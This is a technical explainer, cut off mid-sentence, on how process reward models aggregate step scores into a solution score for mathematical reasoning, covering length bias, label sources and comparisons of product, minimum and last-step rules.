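# Combining step scores in process reward models: length bias, corrections and reliability on long solutions

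## What a process reward model scores and how step scores become one solution score

A language model usually writes its solution to a mathematics problem as a series of steps. A process reward model (PRM) is a second model that scores each step, usually between 0 and 1, while an outcome reward model (ORM) gives one score to the whole solution. Developers use PRMs to pick the best of several solutions sampled for the same problem, to guide the search for a solution, and to supply the reward when they train the solution-writing model further.

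Choosing between whole solutions requires one score for each. A PRM pipeline that does this therefore uses an aggregation rule, a function that combines the step scores into one solution score. The rule can cause two problems when solutions differ in length. The solution score may be biased, meaning that it changes with length even when correctness stays the same. Discrimination, the probability that a correct solution outscores an incorrect one, may also fall as solutions get longer. A pipeline can have either problem without the other.

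### Scoring outcomes and scoring steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on the final result with feedback on the reasoning. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI with a stronger model and harder problems. They trained their outcome reward model (ORM) on automatic checks of each solution's final answer and used its prediction at the last token as the solution's score. A solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning therefore counted as correct in training.

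Their PRM learned from labels on individual steps. It scores each step after that step's last token, so one pass over the text yields all the step scores. Each score depends on the problem and everything written up to that point, so step 5 is scored as a continuation of steps 1 to 4. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formally defines a PRM as a model that returns a vector $(p_1, \dots, p_T)$ for a solution of $T$ steps, with every entry in $[0,1]$. An ORM returns one number however long the solution is.

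The rule that divides a solution into steps, called its segmentation, is a convention and is often based on typography. Lightman and colleagues trained their solution-writing model to put each step on a new line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier*, treated every line as a step, including in Python programs. For competition problems, they first had GPT-4 break the reference solutions into lines so that the model they trained on them would write its solutions in the same format.

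Other definitions are based on content. *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024) defines a step as the smallest unit of operation, such as one calculation or one deduction, while *StepWiser* (2025) treats each coherent chunk of reasoning as a step. The same argument may therefore count as twelve steps under one definition and four under another.

### Where the step labels come from

A PRM needs examples of good and bad steps, which usually come from one of three sources. The most direct is human judgement. Lightman and colleagues hired labelers to mark steps as positive, negative or neutral. Positive steps were correct and moved the solution forward, while neutral steps were acceptable but didn't clearly help. In most of the work, the labelers stopped at the first negative step. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, and few groups can afford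 to collect that many.

Monte Carlo labels replace the reader with sampling. The developer cuts a solution after step $t$, has a model write $K$ fresh continuations from there, and counts how many reach the right answer:

$$c_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations with the right answer}}{K}.$$

Wang and colleagues used 32 continuations per step for grade-school problems and 8 for competition problems. They trained on soft labels, which are the fraction of continuations that succeeded. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds and 0 if none does. A step with three successes out of eight therefore gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. Either label can be misleading, because the model that writes the continuations may recover from an incorrect step or make a mistake after a correct one.

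The third source is a language model acting as judge. Zeng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct look for the earliest error in each solution, with the reference answer in its prompt. When they checked a small sample by hand, they agreed with 83% of its "all correct" verdicts and 70% of its "contains an error" verdicts. The quality of the labels seems to depend on the prompt, since agreement with the "all correct" verdicts fell to 7% when they removed the reference answer and the definitions of good and bad steps.

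Zhang and colleagues trained PRMs on all three kinds of label and tested them on ProcessBench, a benchmark in which a model must find the first wrong step or declare that there is none. Human labels gave an average F1 score (a balance of accuracy on flawed and on flawless solutions) of 56.5, judge labels 46.5, and their own Monte Carlo labels 40.1, although the human set was less than a third the size of the other two. Monte Carlo data gave better results when they kept only the solutions where sampling and the judge agreed on the location of the error, about 40% of the total. A survey from August 2026, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, still describes automatic labels as liable to lag behind human or language-model judgements. A human or a judge also assesses the step itself, whereas a Monte Carlo label estimates the chance of finishing correctly from that point.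 This difference affects which aggregation rule fits.

### Why a solution needs one number

Developers most often use the solution score for best-of-N. They sample a candidate pool of $N$ solutions $S_1, \dots, S_N$ to one problem and keep the one with the highest solution score $R(S_i)$. Lightman and colleagues sampled 1,860 solutions per problem, and the solution their PRM ranked first had the right final answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems.

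Score-weighted voting chooses an answer instead of a solution. It adds up the scores of all candidates that end in the same answer $a$ and takes the answer with the largest total:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i:\, a_i = a} R(S_i).$$

Suppose two candidates answer 12, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, and a third answers 15, with a score of 0.8. Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring candidate and returns 15. Weighted voting adds the scores for each answer and returns 12, which totals 0.9. The evidence on which works better is mixed. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from weighted voting, but in *SCAN* (2025), which proposes a way to clean Monte Carlo labels, voting gave better results than picking the top solution.

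The two procedures also use the score differently. Best-of-N uses only the order of the candidates, so taking the logarithm of every score does not change which one is selected. A weighted vote adds the scores for each answer, so their sizes matter too. Logarithms of probabilities are zero or negative, so if they were used as weights, an additional vote for an answer could lower its total but never raise it.

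Training also requires a single score when the reward comes only at the end of a solution. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* (2023) aggregates the step scores and uses the result as the reward for the whole solution.

### The aggregation rules

*StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026), an independent researcher's benchmark for aggregation rules, gives the example of a solution whose four steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Five common rules each combine these step scores into a different solution score.

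| Rule | Formula | Score for (0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Product | $\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$ | 0.454 |
| Minimum | $\min_t p_t$ | 0.7 |
| Last step | $p_T$ | 0.9 |
| Arithmetic mean | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$ | 0.825 |
| Geometric mean | $\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t\right)^{1/T}$ | 0.821 |

Lightman and colleagues interpret the product of the step scores as the probability that every step is correct. The minimum rule scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step. The last-step rule uses only the final step's score, though the text of the earlier steps still influences that score. The geometric mean takes the nth root of the product for a solution with n steps, so the score doesn't fall merely because there are more factors to multiply.

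Less common rules add the step scores, $\sum_t p_t$, or transform them before adding or averaging. The sum of logarithms, $\sum_t \log p_t$, is the logarithm of the product, so it ranks solutions in the same order as the product. The sum of log-odds, $\sum_t \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$, gives a different ranking. Wang and colleagues tried both of these sums. They also averaged the odds, $p_t/(1-p_t)$, as did *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024). Averaging the odds lets scores close to 1 dominate, because 0.99 becomes 99 while 0.9 becomes 9.

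The maximum, $\max_t p_t$, scores a solution by its best step, so a bad solution can score well because of one good step. *Let's Reinforce Step by Step* suggests in its defense that one decisively good step may be all a right answer needs. Wang and colleagues found that the maximum worked better than the minimum for a PRM trained on soft Monte Carlo labels.

The ranking that the scores in the table produce matters more than their absolute values. The choice of rule can change that ranking even when the PRM's step scores stay the same. Suppose a rival solution to the problem in Zheng's example has only two steps, each scored 0.75. Its product is 0.563 and its minimum is 0.75, so it beats Zheng's example under both of those rules. Its last-step score, arithmetic mean and geometric mean are all 0.75, and it loses under all three.

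Papers differ in how they combine step scores. Zhang and colleagues multiply them, as Lightman and colleagues did. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the scores of PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and takes the minimum for PRMs with real-valued scores, following earlier papers in both cases. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses the arithmetic mean. *Grounding the Score* (2026), a paper on PRMs for problems with images, uses the geometric mean because its method rescales the size of step rewards and so needs a rule that is sensitive to size. The method first shifts the rewards onto a positive scale, because they can be negative and neither a product nor a geometric mean makes much sense with negative values.

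Different rules for combining step scores can reach similar accuracy while choosing different solutions. Lightman and colleagues compared the product and the minimum, counting neutral steps as either good or bad, and all four combinations had accuracies between 77.4% and 78.2%. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), using the last step's score beat using the product by a full point on average for one solution-writing model and by 0.1 points or less for two others. Zheng applied the product and the geometric mean to the same step scores from a Qwen PRM, with 32 candidates per problem. On 500 competition problems, the two rules chose different solutions 216 times but got 372 and 369 answers right. In 149 of those 216 cases, both solutions had the right answer, so the disagreement did not affect accuracy.

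The choice of aggregation rule also matters for the oversight of AI systems. Lightman and colleagues argued that supervising steps is inherently safer than supervising outcomes because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* suggested that the method might improve both capability and alignment. But anyone who uses step scores to judge a long solution gets a verdict that depends on the aggregation rule as well as on the steps.

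### Number of steps and amount of text

"Length" can mean the number of steps $T$ or the amount of text in each step. For a given solution, the segmentation rule determines both. A 600-word solution averages 30 words per step if the rule splits it into 20 steps, and 120 if it splits it into five. But the number of steps and the length of each step affect the solution score in different ways.

Step-count bias is a change in the solution score caused by the number of steps, with correctness held fixed. It arises through the aggregation rule, because the number of steps sets how many factors the product has or how many candidates there are for the minimum. With the step scores held fixed, one can calculate this effect by hand. Verbosity bias is a change in a step's score caused by the amount of text, with the meaning held fixed, as when rewriting a step at twice the length changes its score.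 This bias arises inside the PRM, before aggregation, so dividing by the number of steps cannot correct it.

Editing a solution can change its score in two ways. For example, deleting a step removes one factor from the product, but it also changes the context of every later step, so the PRM may score those steps differently. Zheng therefore separates the mechanical part of the score change from the part due to rescoring.

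### When a longer solution deserves a lower score

Even a good scorer can give longer solutions lower scores on average, because harder problems tend to need more steps and models fail on them more often. In Wang and colleagues' data, solutions averaged 4.5 steps for grade-school problems and 11.0 for competition problems, though the second figure comes from a larger model, so the comparison is rough.

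Long solutions can score lower on average even when the scorer has no length bias. Suppose a scorer gives every correct solution 0.9 and every incorrect one 0.3, whatever the length. If 80% of the short solutions and 40% of the long ones are correct, the short solutions average 0.78 and the long ones 0.54. The gap of 0.24 comes entirely from the difference in how often the solutions are correct, but a plot of score against step count over a mixed set of problems would still slope downwards.

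Comparing only correct solutions with each other removes most of this, but not all. Most long solutions come from hard problems, where a PRM may give middling scores to sound steps because it is worse at telling right steps from wrong ones. Solutions judged correct by their final answers may also contain flawed steps. When Zhang and colleagues had people read such solutions, a substantial share did, and the share rose with problem difficulty. A low PRM score for a long solution with flawed steps is accurate, even though checking the final answer would mark the solution correct.

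Best-of-N compares candidate solutions to a single problem, so problem difficulty is the same for all of them. Length may still help predict which candidates are correct, since a long attempt may have gone off track or a short one may have skipped a necessary case. If long attempts at a problem are wrong more often, a rule that penalizes step count will pick more right answers for that problem. The rule is still biased, because it would penalize a correct long solution just as readily as an incorrect one.

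## Choosing a rule that fits what the step score estimates

A step score of 0.8 can mean at least three things. If it is the probability that the step is correct, that supports multiplying the step scores. If it is the probability that a solution continued from that step will end in the right answer, that supports using the last step's score. If it only means that the step looks sounder than one scored 0.6, and isn't a probability, that supports using the minimum score. The scores look the same in every case, so anyone choosing a rule should start with the PRM's training labels.

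### The score as the probability that a step is correct

Write $C_t$ for the event that step $t$ is correct. On the correctness reading, each step's score is conditional on the steps before it:

$$p_t = P(C_t \mid C_1, \dots, C_{t-1}).$$

The chain rule of probability multiplies these conditional probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct:

$$P(C_1, \dots, C_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t.$$

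The product rule doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each factor is the probability that a step is right given that the earlier steps are right. Suppose the first step of a two-step solution is right with probability 0.9, and the second is right with probability 0.8 if the first is. Then both are right with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The second step may be almost certain to be wrong if the first is wrong, but that doesn't affect the calculation.

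Human labels come close to meeting this condition. Lightman and colleagues' labelers usually stopped at the first wrong step, so the PRM mostly learned to score steps that follow correct ones. It had little training on steps that come after an error, and its scores for them may be unreliable. The product still works well in this case because later scores cannot raise it. If step 4 scores 0.1, the product is at most 0.1.

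The product of the step scores is a reliable probability only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that about 90% of steps scored 0.9 are correct. Lightman and colleagues noticed that their large PRM slightly favored positive labels, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave a negative label a probability above 20%. Even a small bias compounds over many steps. If ten steps are each correct with probability 0.97, the product is 0.74, but a PRM that scores each of them 0.99 gives 0.90. Calibration also depends on the mix of solutions in the training data. Lightman and colleagues deliberately showed their labelers convincing wrong solutions, and only 14.2% of the labeled solutions ended correctly. Errors may be much rarer or more common in an ordinary candidate pool than in that data.

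It also matters whether PRM800K's neutral steps count as correct. If neutral counts as positive, the product estimates the probability that the solution contains no bad step. If neutral counts as negative, it estimates the probability that every step also makes progress, and a valid solution with one harmless restatement fails that test. Lightman and colleagues reported these best-of-1,860 accuracies:

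| Treatment of neutral steps | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as positive | 78.2% | 77.6% |
| Counted as negative | 77.4% | 77.8% |

The product did best when neutral steps counted as positive and worst when they counted as negative, as the correctness reading would predict. But the test had 500 problems, so the whole range of 0.8 points is four problems, and the standard error of a single accuracy near 78% is about 1.9 points. The table is weak evidence for any ordering of the rules, and Lightman and colleagues called the differences minor. They kept the product, while noting that it slightly disfavors solutions with more steps.

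### The score as a forecast of the final answer

A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels learns to estimate something else, the chance of finishing correctly:

$$v_t = P(\text{right final answer} \mid \text{steps } 1, \dots, t).$$

The scores $v_1, \dots, v_T$ are successive forecasts of a single event. Each one replaces the one before it, as Friday's forecast of Saturday's weather replaces Tuesday's, and the last is based on the whole solution. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues argue that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels should score a solution by its last step. Multiplying the forecasts makes no sense because they depend on one another, and there is little justification for taking the lowest one.

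Suppose a solution has ten steps and the chance of a right answer stays at 0.8 throughout. The solution still has a 0.8 chance of being right at the end. The product gives

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.107,$$

because it has counted the same doubt ten times. If one wanted to build the final forecast by multiplication, the factors would have to be the changes from one forecast to the next:

$$v_T = v_1 \times \frac{v_2}{v_1} \times \frac{v_3}{v_2} \times \cdots \times \frac{v_T}{v_{T-1}}.$$

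Everything cancels except $v_T$. In the steady example, every ratio is 1 and the result stays at 0.8.

The minimum has a different flaw, which is that an early low score can still determine the result after later steps have resolved the doubt. Suppose a solution opens with a sound but unusual idea that the sampling model rarely completes, and its forecasts are 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.95. A more conventional attempt has forecasts of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The last-step rule ranks the unusual solution higher, by 0.95 to 0.5. The minimum ranks the conventional one higher, by 0.5 to 0.3, and so does the product, by 0.108 to 0.080.

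In practice the two readings overlap. Soft labels fit the forecast reading directly, but a hard label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds. If each continuation has a 0.2 chance of success, at least one of eight will succeed with probability $1 - 0.8^8 \approx 0.83$. Most such steps get a label of 1, so hard labels are closer to a judgement on whether the solution can still be saved.

Zhang and colleagues varied the share of the eight continuations that had to succeed before a step counted as correct. As they raised the threshold from zero to 7/8, best-of-8 accuracy fell from 65.5% to 64.4%, and the F1 score on ProcessBench fell from 40.2 to 29.5. A likely reason is that a strict threshold marks difficult steps as wrong.

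Some of that confusion remains even with the threshold at zero. A good PRM should pass ProcessBench's flawless solutions. The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own 860,000 Monte Carlo examples passed 91.2% of the flawless solutions to grade-school problems but only 41.3% of those to olympiad problems. A PRM trained on a language model's judgments of the same solutions passed 99.0% and 97.1%. The Monte Carlo PRM's low pass rate on olympiad problems would be expected if it gives low scores to correct steps in problems that the sampling model usually fails. Not every PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels rejects so many flawless olympiad solutions. One trained on Math-Shepherd, a public set of such labels, passed 93.8% of them, but it caught only 7.4% of the errors in the flawed olympiad solutions, so it was passing almost everything.

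The drawback of the last-step rule is that it turns the PRM into something close to an outcome reward model, because the final step usually contains the answer. Zhang and colleagues recommend the rule for Monte Carlo labels but add that this use departs from the original purpose of PRMs. With some PRMs, the minimum rule often has the same effect, since it gives the same score as the last-step rule whenever the lowest step score falls on the final step. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, this happened in 54.6% of solutions for EurusPRM-Stage1 and 44.5% for Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, compared with 17.5% for their own 7B model.

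### The score as a warning

Many PRMs give scores that separate good steps from bad ones reasonably well but aren't probabilities. The minimum suits these PRMs because it ranks solutions using only the order of the step scores. Suppose solution A has step scores of 0.9 and 0.5, and solution B has 0.7 and 0.7. B wins under both the minimum, by 0.7 to 0.5, and the product, by 0.49 to 0.45. A second PRM puts the steps in the same order but on a different scale, so that 0.5 becomes 0.6, 0.7 becomes 0.72 and 0.9 becomes 0.95. B still wins under the minimum, but A now wins under the product, by 0.57 to 0.52.

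Ranking solutions by their last or maximum step score also gives the same order after such a change of scale, since each rule takes a single score from the list. The reason to prefer the minimum is the assumption that one wrong step is enough to spoil a mathematical solution, in which case a solution should be judged by its lowest-scoring step.

The minimum uses only the lowest step score, which loses information when the other scores are informative too. It gives a solution scored 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 the same score as one scored 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, though most readers would trust the first more. If the step scores are well-calibrated probabilities of correctness, the product makes better use of them.

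### What the comparisons found

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* gave early evidence that the best rule depends on the labels. The paper compared seven rules using Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, and reward models trained on PRM800K's human labels or Math-Shepherd's automatic ones. The last-step rule did not do very well with the human labels. It worked much better with Math-Shepherd's labels, and also when the reward model was trained on a mixture of step labels and whole-solution labels. This fits the argument about forecasts, because in both cases the reward model was trained to base its final score on whether answers were right. The paper shows the comparison as curves without a table of values, so the evidence is stronger for the direction of the effect than for its size.

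A separate test in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* is consistent with this. The human-labeled PRM judged individual steps correctly 80.4% of the time but whole solutions only 63.5%. Adding whole-solution labels to its training raised its accuracy on whole solutions to 74.4% and left its accuracy on steps almost unchanged at 79.8%.

How the score was used also mattered. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, the product generally worked well for weighted voting and the minimum for best-of-N. One plausible reason the product suits voting is that it falls close to zero for doubtful solutions, so even many of them add little to the vote. In one of the paper's examples, 139 sampled solutions gave the answer 36 and 99 gave the correct answer, 10. A plain majority vote would have returned 36. The scores summed to 11.3 for 36 and 23.7 for 10, so the weighted vote returned 10.

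Zhang and colleagues put numbers on the link between labels and rules. They sampled eight solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, chose among them with PRMs that differed in their training labels, and averaged the accuracy over seven benchmarks:

| Training labels | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, hard, 860,000 examples | 65.9 | 64.1 | 66.7 |
| Monte Carlo, hard, 3 million | 65.5 | 64.0 | 66.9 |
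| Monte Carlo, soft, 3 million | 64.4 | 63.7 | 65.5 |
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd, 440,000 | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.4 |
| Human, PRM800K, 264,000 | 64.9 | 65.6 | 64.7 |
| Language-model judge, 860,000 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.3 |

Using the last step's score gave the best result in all four rows with Monte Carlo labels, beating the product by 0.8 to 1.4 points and the minimum by 0.5 to 2.9. It gave the worst result with human labels, while with judge labels it tied with the product and trailed the minimum by 0.3 points. A plain majority vote over the same eight solutions scored 66.2. Only two entries in the table beat that, both last-step scores from PRMs with hard Monte Carlo labels.

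The choice of rule can change which PRM looks better. The PRM trained on human labels beats the one trained on Math-Shepherd by 64.9 to 64.3 under the product, but loses by 64.7 to 65.4 under the last step. Comparing PRMs under a single rule therefore partly measures how well that rule suits each model.

The pattern is much less clear in PRMs that other groups trained. Three of those that Zhang and colleagues tested also learned from Monte Carlo labels, and none of the three did best with the last step:

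| PRM | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.2 | 64.5 | 64.1 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.9 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 64.9 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

Much of this comes from one benchmark, MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics. With RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B, the last step gets 64.0% on MMLU STEM and the product gets 69.5%. On the other six benchmarks the last step is ahead, averaging 63.9% against 63.3%. The same reversal occurs on a smaller scale with Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, but with RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B the product stays ahead even without MMLU STEM. With the human-labeled PRM, the product's narrow lead over the last step also depends on that benchmark. On the other six, the last step is ahead by less than 0.2 points, though the minimum still beats both.

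The best rule also depends on the model that writes the solutions. Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with solutions from the larger Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, and the PRM trained on Math-Shepherd no longer scored highest with the last step, getting 69.3 against 69.5 with the product and 69.4 with the minimum. Skywork-PRM-7B went from doing best with the last step to doing worst with it. On three Chinese benchmarks with the larger model, the human-labeled PRM did best with the last step, scoring 83.3 against 82.4 with the product, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

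In 2025, Cinquin and colleagues ran a wider comparison, applying six rules to scores from the PRM Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on 23 problem sets. The last step scored 72.7, the minimum 72.2, the arithmetic mean 72.1, the product 72.0, the maximum 68.8 and the sum 67.6. Zhang and colleagues had trained that PRM on the Monte Carlo examples that passed their check against a judge, so its labels ought to fit the correctness reading fairly well. In their own test the product did come first, with 67.6, followed by the minimum with 67.1 and the last step with 66.1, but Cinquin and colleagues found the reverse order for these three rules.

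The training labels are a sensible guide to which rule to try first, but they don't determine which will be most accurate. The argument against multiplying forecasts is mathematically sound, but whether following it improves accuracy also depends on the problems, the model that writes the solutions and how closely the PRM learned what its labels measure. Comparing the rules takes little extra compute because they can all use the same step scores, so a developer can try them all on a few hundred problems of the kind the pipeline will face. However, a gap of one percentage point on 500 problems is only five problems, so a small lead in such a test is a poor reason to abandon a rule that fits the labels.

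### When a solution can recover from an error

Using the product or the minimum of the step scores is justified if one wrong step ruins a solution. That is often false for agents, which are language models that act through tools such as search engines and calculators. An agent may send a malformed request, read the error message and try again. The failed request was a mistake, but it does not harm the final answer.

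In *ToolComp*, a 2025 benchmark for agents that use several tools, the maximum was the best rule, possibly because agents can recover from failed calls. Suppose an agent's failed call scores 0.1, its corrected call 0.9 and its answer 0.85. The minimum is 0.1 and the product is 0.077. A mediocre attempt with three steps, each scored 0.5, has a minimum of 0.5 and a product of 0.125, so it wins under both rules. Under the maximum, the agent that recovered wins by 0.9 to 0.5. A high score at any step may show that the agent obtained the fact it needed, in which case its earlier errors matter little.

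The last step's score would also favor the recovered attempt in this example. It is safer than the maximum where an agent can find the right fact and then misuse it, because the maximum ignores any mistake made after the best step. That is a serious weakness in written mathematics, where later steps build on earlier ones, and the maximum came 3.9 points behind the last step in Cinquin and colleagues' comparison. The maximum did better than the minimum with Wang and colleagues' soft labels, which makes more sense if step scores are read as forecasts, since a low early score may then only reflect a hard problem.

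The distinction also applies to mathematical solutions that explicitly correct an earlier line. A PRM can be right to give the replaced line a low score, but the product and the minimum then lower the score of the whole solution for an error that has already been fixed. A solution with a correct final argument can therefore rank below a weaker one without any self-correction.

### Rules in current use

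Papers from 2026 use different default rules. *Grounding the Score* uses the geometric mean, while *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses the product for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for others. That split fits the correctness and warning readings of the step score well.

Convention strongly influences the choice of rule. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed Lightman and colleagues and multiplied the step scores of every PRM, even though several of those PRMs were trained on Monte Carlo labels and Zhang and colleagues themselves advise against multiplying such scores. Anyone who inherits a pipeline should therefore check whether its rule was chosen to suit the PRM's labels or taken from an earlier paper about a different PRM.

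### How much accuracy depends on the choice

For most PRMs, choosing between the product, the minimum and the last step has changed average accuracy by less than three points, and often by less than one. The largest gaps in Zhang and colleagues' tables are for the two EurusPRM models, whose step scores come from a model trained only on whole-solution labels. For EurusPRM-Stage2, the minimum beat the last step by 4.1 points on the seven main benchmarks and beat the product by 4.4 points on the Chinese ones. The maximum and the sum are riskier in mathematics, where they scored about four to five points below the best rule in Cinquin and colleagues' test.

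These small differences are weak evidence about length bias. An aggregation rule can change the accuracy on a problem only if the candidate pool contains both right and wrong answers. On the grade-school problems in Zhang and colleagues' test, at least one of the eight solutions was right 98.1% of the time and a majority vote was right 96.7% of the time, which leaves little room for a rule to do better or worse. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the three rules' accuracies differed by at most 0.2 points on those problems and by up to 2.1 points on OlympiadBench, a much harder set. Averaging results across easy and hard benchmarks hides part of the difference between the rules.

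Accuracy also doesn't change when a rule switches from one correct solution to another. A rule that always picks the shortest of several correct solutions is strongly biased toward short solutions but loses no accuracy. Zheng's comparison of the product with the geometric mean showed that such switches are common in practice.

Gains and losses in accuracy can also cancel. Suppose a rule that penalizes length switches the choice from a longer solution to a shorter one on 40 problems. If the longer solution was correct in 20 of them and the shorter one in the other 20, accuracy stays the same, although all 40 switches favored the shorter solution.

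Finally, length bias affects which solution is chosen only when the candidates differ in length. If all the candidates for a problem have six to eight steps, even a rule with a heavy length penalty will choose much as an unbiased one would. The same rule may behave quite differently when the developer switches to a model whose solutions to a single problem range from five to fifty steps, and the developer could not have predicted this from the earlier accuracy figures.

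## How multiplying step scores penalizes long solutions

Lightman and colleagues wrote that multiplying step scores creates "a slight bias" against solutions with more steps. Nath, Raja and colleagues (2025) reported the same tendency in agents in *ToolComp*, where the products were small and favored shorter attempts. Neither paper gives the size of the effect, but anyone with the step scores can calculate it.

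### What each extra step costs

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

$$\log \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t.$$

A step score is at most 1, so its logarithm is at most 0. With the other scores held fixed, an extra step leaves the product unchanged if it scores exactly 1 and lowers it otherwise. It can never raise it. If all $T$ steps score $p$, the whole solution scores $p^T$:

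| Score of every step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.349 | 0.122 | 0.015 |
| 0.97 | 0.859 | 0.737 | 0.544 | 0.296 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 0.904 | 0.818 | 0.669 |
| 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.961 |

If every step scores 0.97, the product halves about every 23 steps. At 0.99 this takes 69 steps, and at 0.999 almost 700. The size of the bias therefore depends on how close to 1 the PRM scores correct steps. Lightman and colleagues show a correct solution of about 20 steps that had the highest product of 1,860 candidates, on a trigonometry problem that only 0.1% of their samples solved. They picked the example for display, so it isn't typical, but it suggests that a long solution can win under the product when the shorter candidates are wrong and the PRM scores them low.

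Within a candidate pool, the length penalty depends on the difference in the number of steps. Ten extra steps at 0.97 multiply the score by 0.737, whether the solution grows from 5 steps to 15 or from 50 to 60. Some published tests tightly limit how large this difference can get. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* tested the product on solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct capped at 1,024 tokens, roughly a page or two of text. Good results under that cap are weak evidence about pools where some solutions are ten times as long as others.

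### How a flawed solution can beat a correct one

Take two solutions to the same problem. Solution A has 8 steps, one of which is wrong. The PRM gives the wrong step 0.60 and the other seven 0.97 each. Solution B has 25 steps, all correct, and each scores 0.97. Their products are

$$A: \; 0.97^7 \times 0.60 = 0.808 \times 0.60 \approx 0.485, \qquad B: \; 0.97^{25} \approx 0.467.$$

The product picks A, although the PRM gave A's wrong step the lowest score in either solution. None of the other common rules prefers A:

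| Rule | Solution A (flawed) | Solution B (correct) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.485 | 0.467 | A |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.97 | B |
| Last step | 0.97 | 0.97 | Tie |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.924 | 0.97 | B |
| Geometric mean | 0.913 | 0.97 | B |

The last-step rule gives a tie only if A's error comes before its final step. If the error were in the final step, that rule would pick B too.

It helps to express the cost of a bad step in sound steps. One step scored $q$ lowers the product as much as

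$$\frac{\log q}{\log p}$$

steps scored $p$. With $q = 0.60$ and $p = 0.97$, this comes to 16.8, so the product treats one probable error as about as serious as 17 sound steps. B would have won with 23 steps, at 0.496, but it loses from 24 steps on.

The number of sound steps that lower the product as much as one wrong step depends heavily on the quality of the PRM. If the wrong step scored 0.10, it would lower the product as much as 76 sound steps. If it still scored 0.60 but sound steps scored 0.99, it would lower the product as much as 51. A PRM that separates good and bad steps sharply will therefore rarely make this kind of mistake, even when step scores are multiplied.

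Many PRMs don't sharply separate correct steps from wrong ones. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM correctly classified 95.36% of correct steps but only 30.66% of wrong ones. A score of 0.60 for a wrong step is therefore quite plausible. The paper attributes the problem partly to unbalanced training data. In the PRM800K training dataset, 73.1% of the labeled steps are correct, although most of the solutions fail.

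If the PRM missed A's error and gave that step 0.97 as well, A's product would rise to 0.784. The other four rules would then score the two solutions equally, but the product would still rank A higher, purely because A is shorter.

### When a longer solution should score lower

Multiplying the scores favors A, which was the better choice if the scores are calibrated probabilities that each step is correct given the earlier ones. A then has a 48.5% chance of containing no wrong step, and B has a 46.7% chance. Each step of B looks safe, but 25 steps with a 3% risk each contain 0.75 errors on average. A turned out to be flawed and B correct in this example, but over many such pairs, the solution like A would be flawless slightly more often.

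Ye, Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models*, define the score of a solution as this product. They also note that if every step has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the position of the first error follows a geometric distribution:

$$P(\text{first error at step } t) = (1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}\varepsilon, \qquad P(\text{no error in } T \text{ steps}) = (1-\varepsilon)^T.$$

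A test sample from PRM800K contained 1,152 steps, of which 129 (11.2%) were wrong. At that rate, the chance that a solution contains no wrong step is 30.5% for 10 steps and 9.3% for 20. Errors are probably rarer in ordinary solutions than in PRM800K, but at any constant error rate, this chance falls with every added step.

In practice, error rates vary between steps, and restating the problem is much less likely to introduce an error than evaluating an integral. The product can account for this if the PRM scores the steps accordingly. A restatement scored 0.9999 lowers the product by only 0.01%, so spelling out many trivial steps would barely reduce the solution's score.

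By the definition used so far, even this ideal product has a step-count bias, since a correct solution with 25 steps scores lower than a correct one with 8. But correctness isn't known when solutions are scored, and the lower score reflects a higher risk of error, so removing the penalty would lead to worse choices between solutions. The penalty becomes a fault when the step scores are miscalibrated, when it depends on how the text is divided into steps, or when the goal is a correct final answer and the solver can correct earlier errors.

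### Small scoring errors compound

Imagine a PRM that scores 0.97 for steps that are really correct with probability 0.999. An error of 0.029 on a single step looks harmless. Over 30 steps, the product should be

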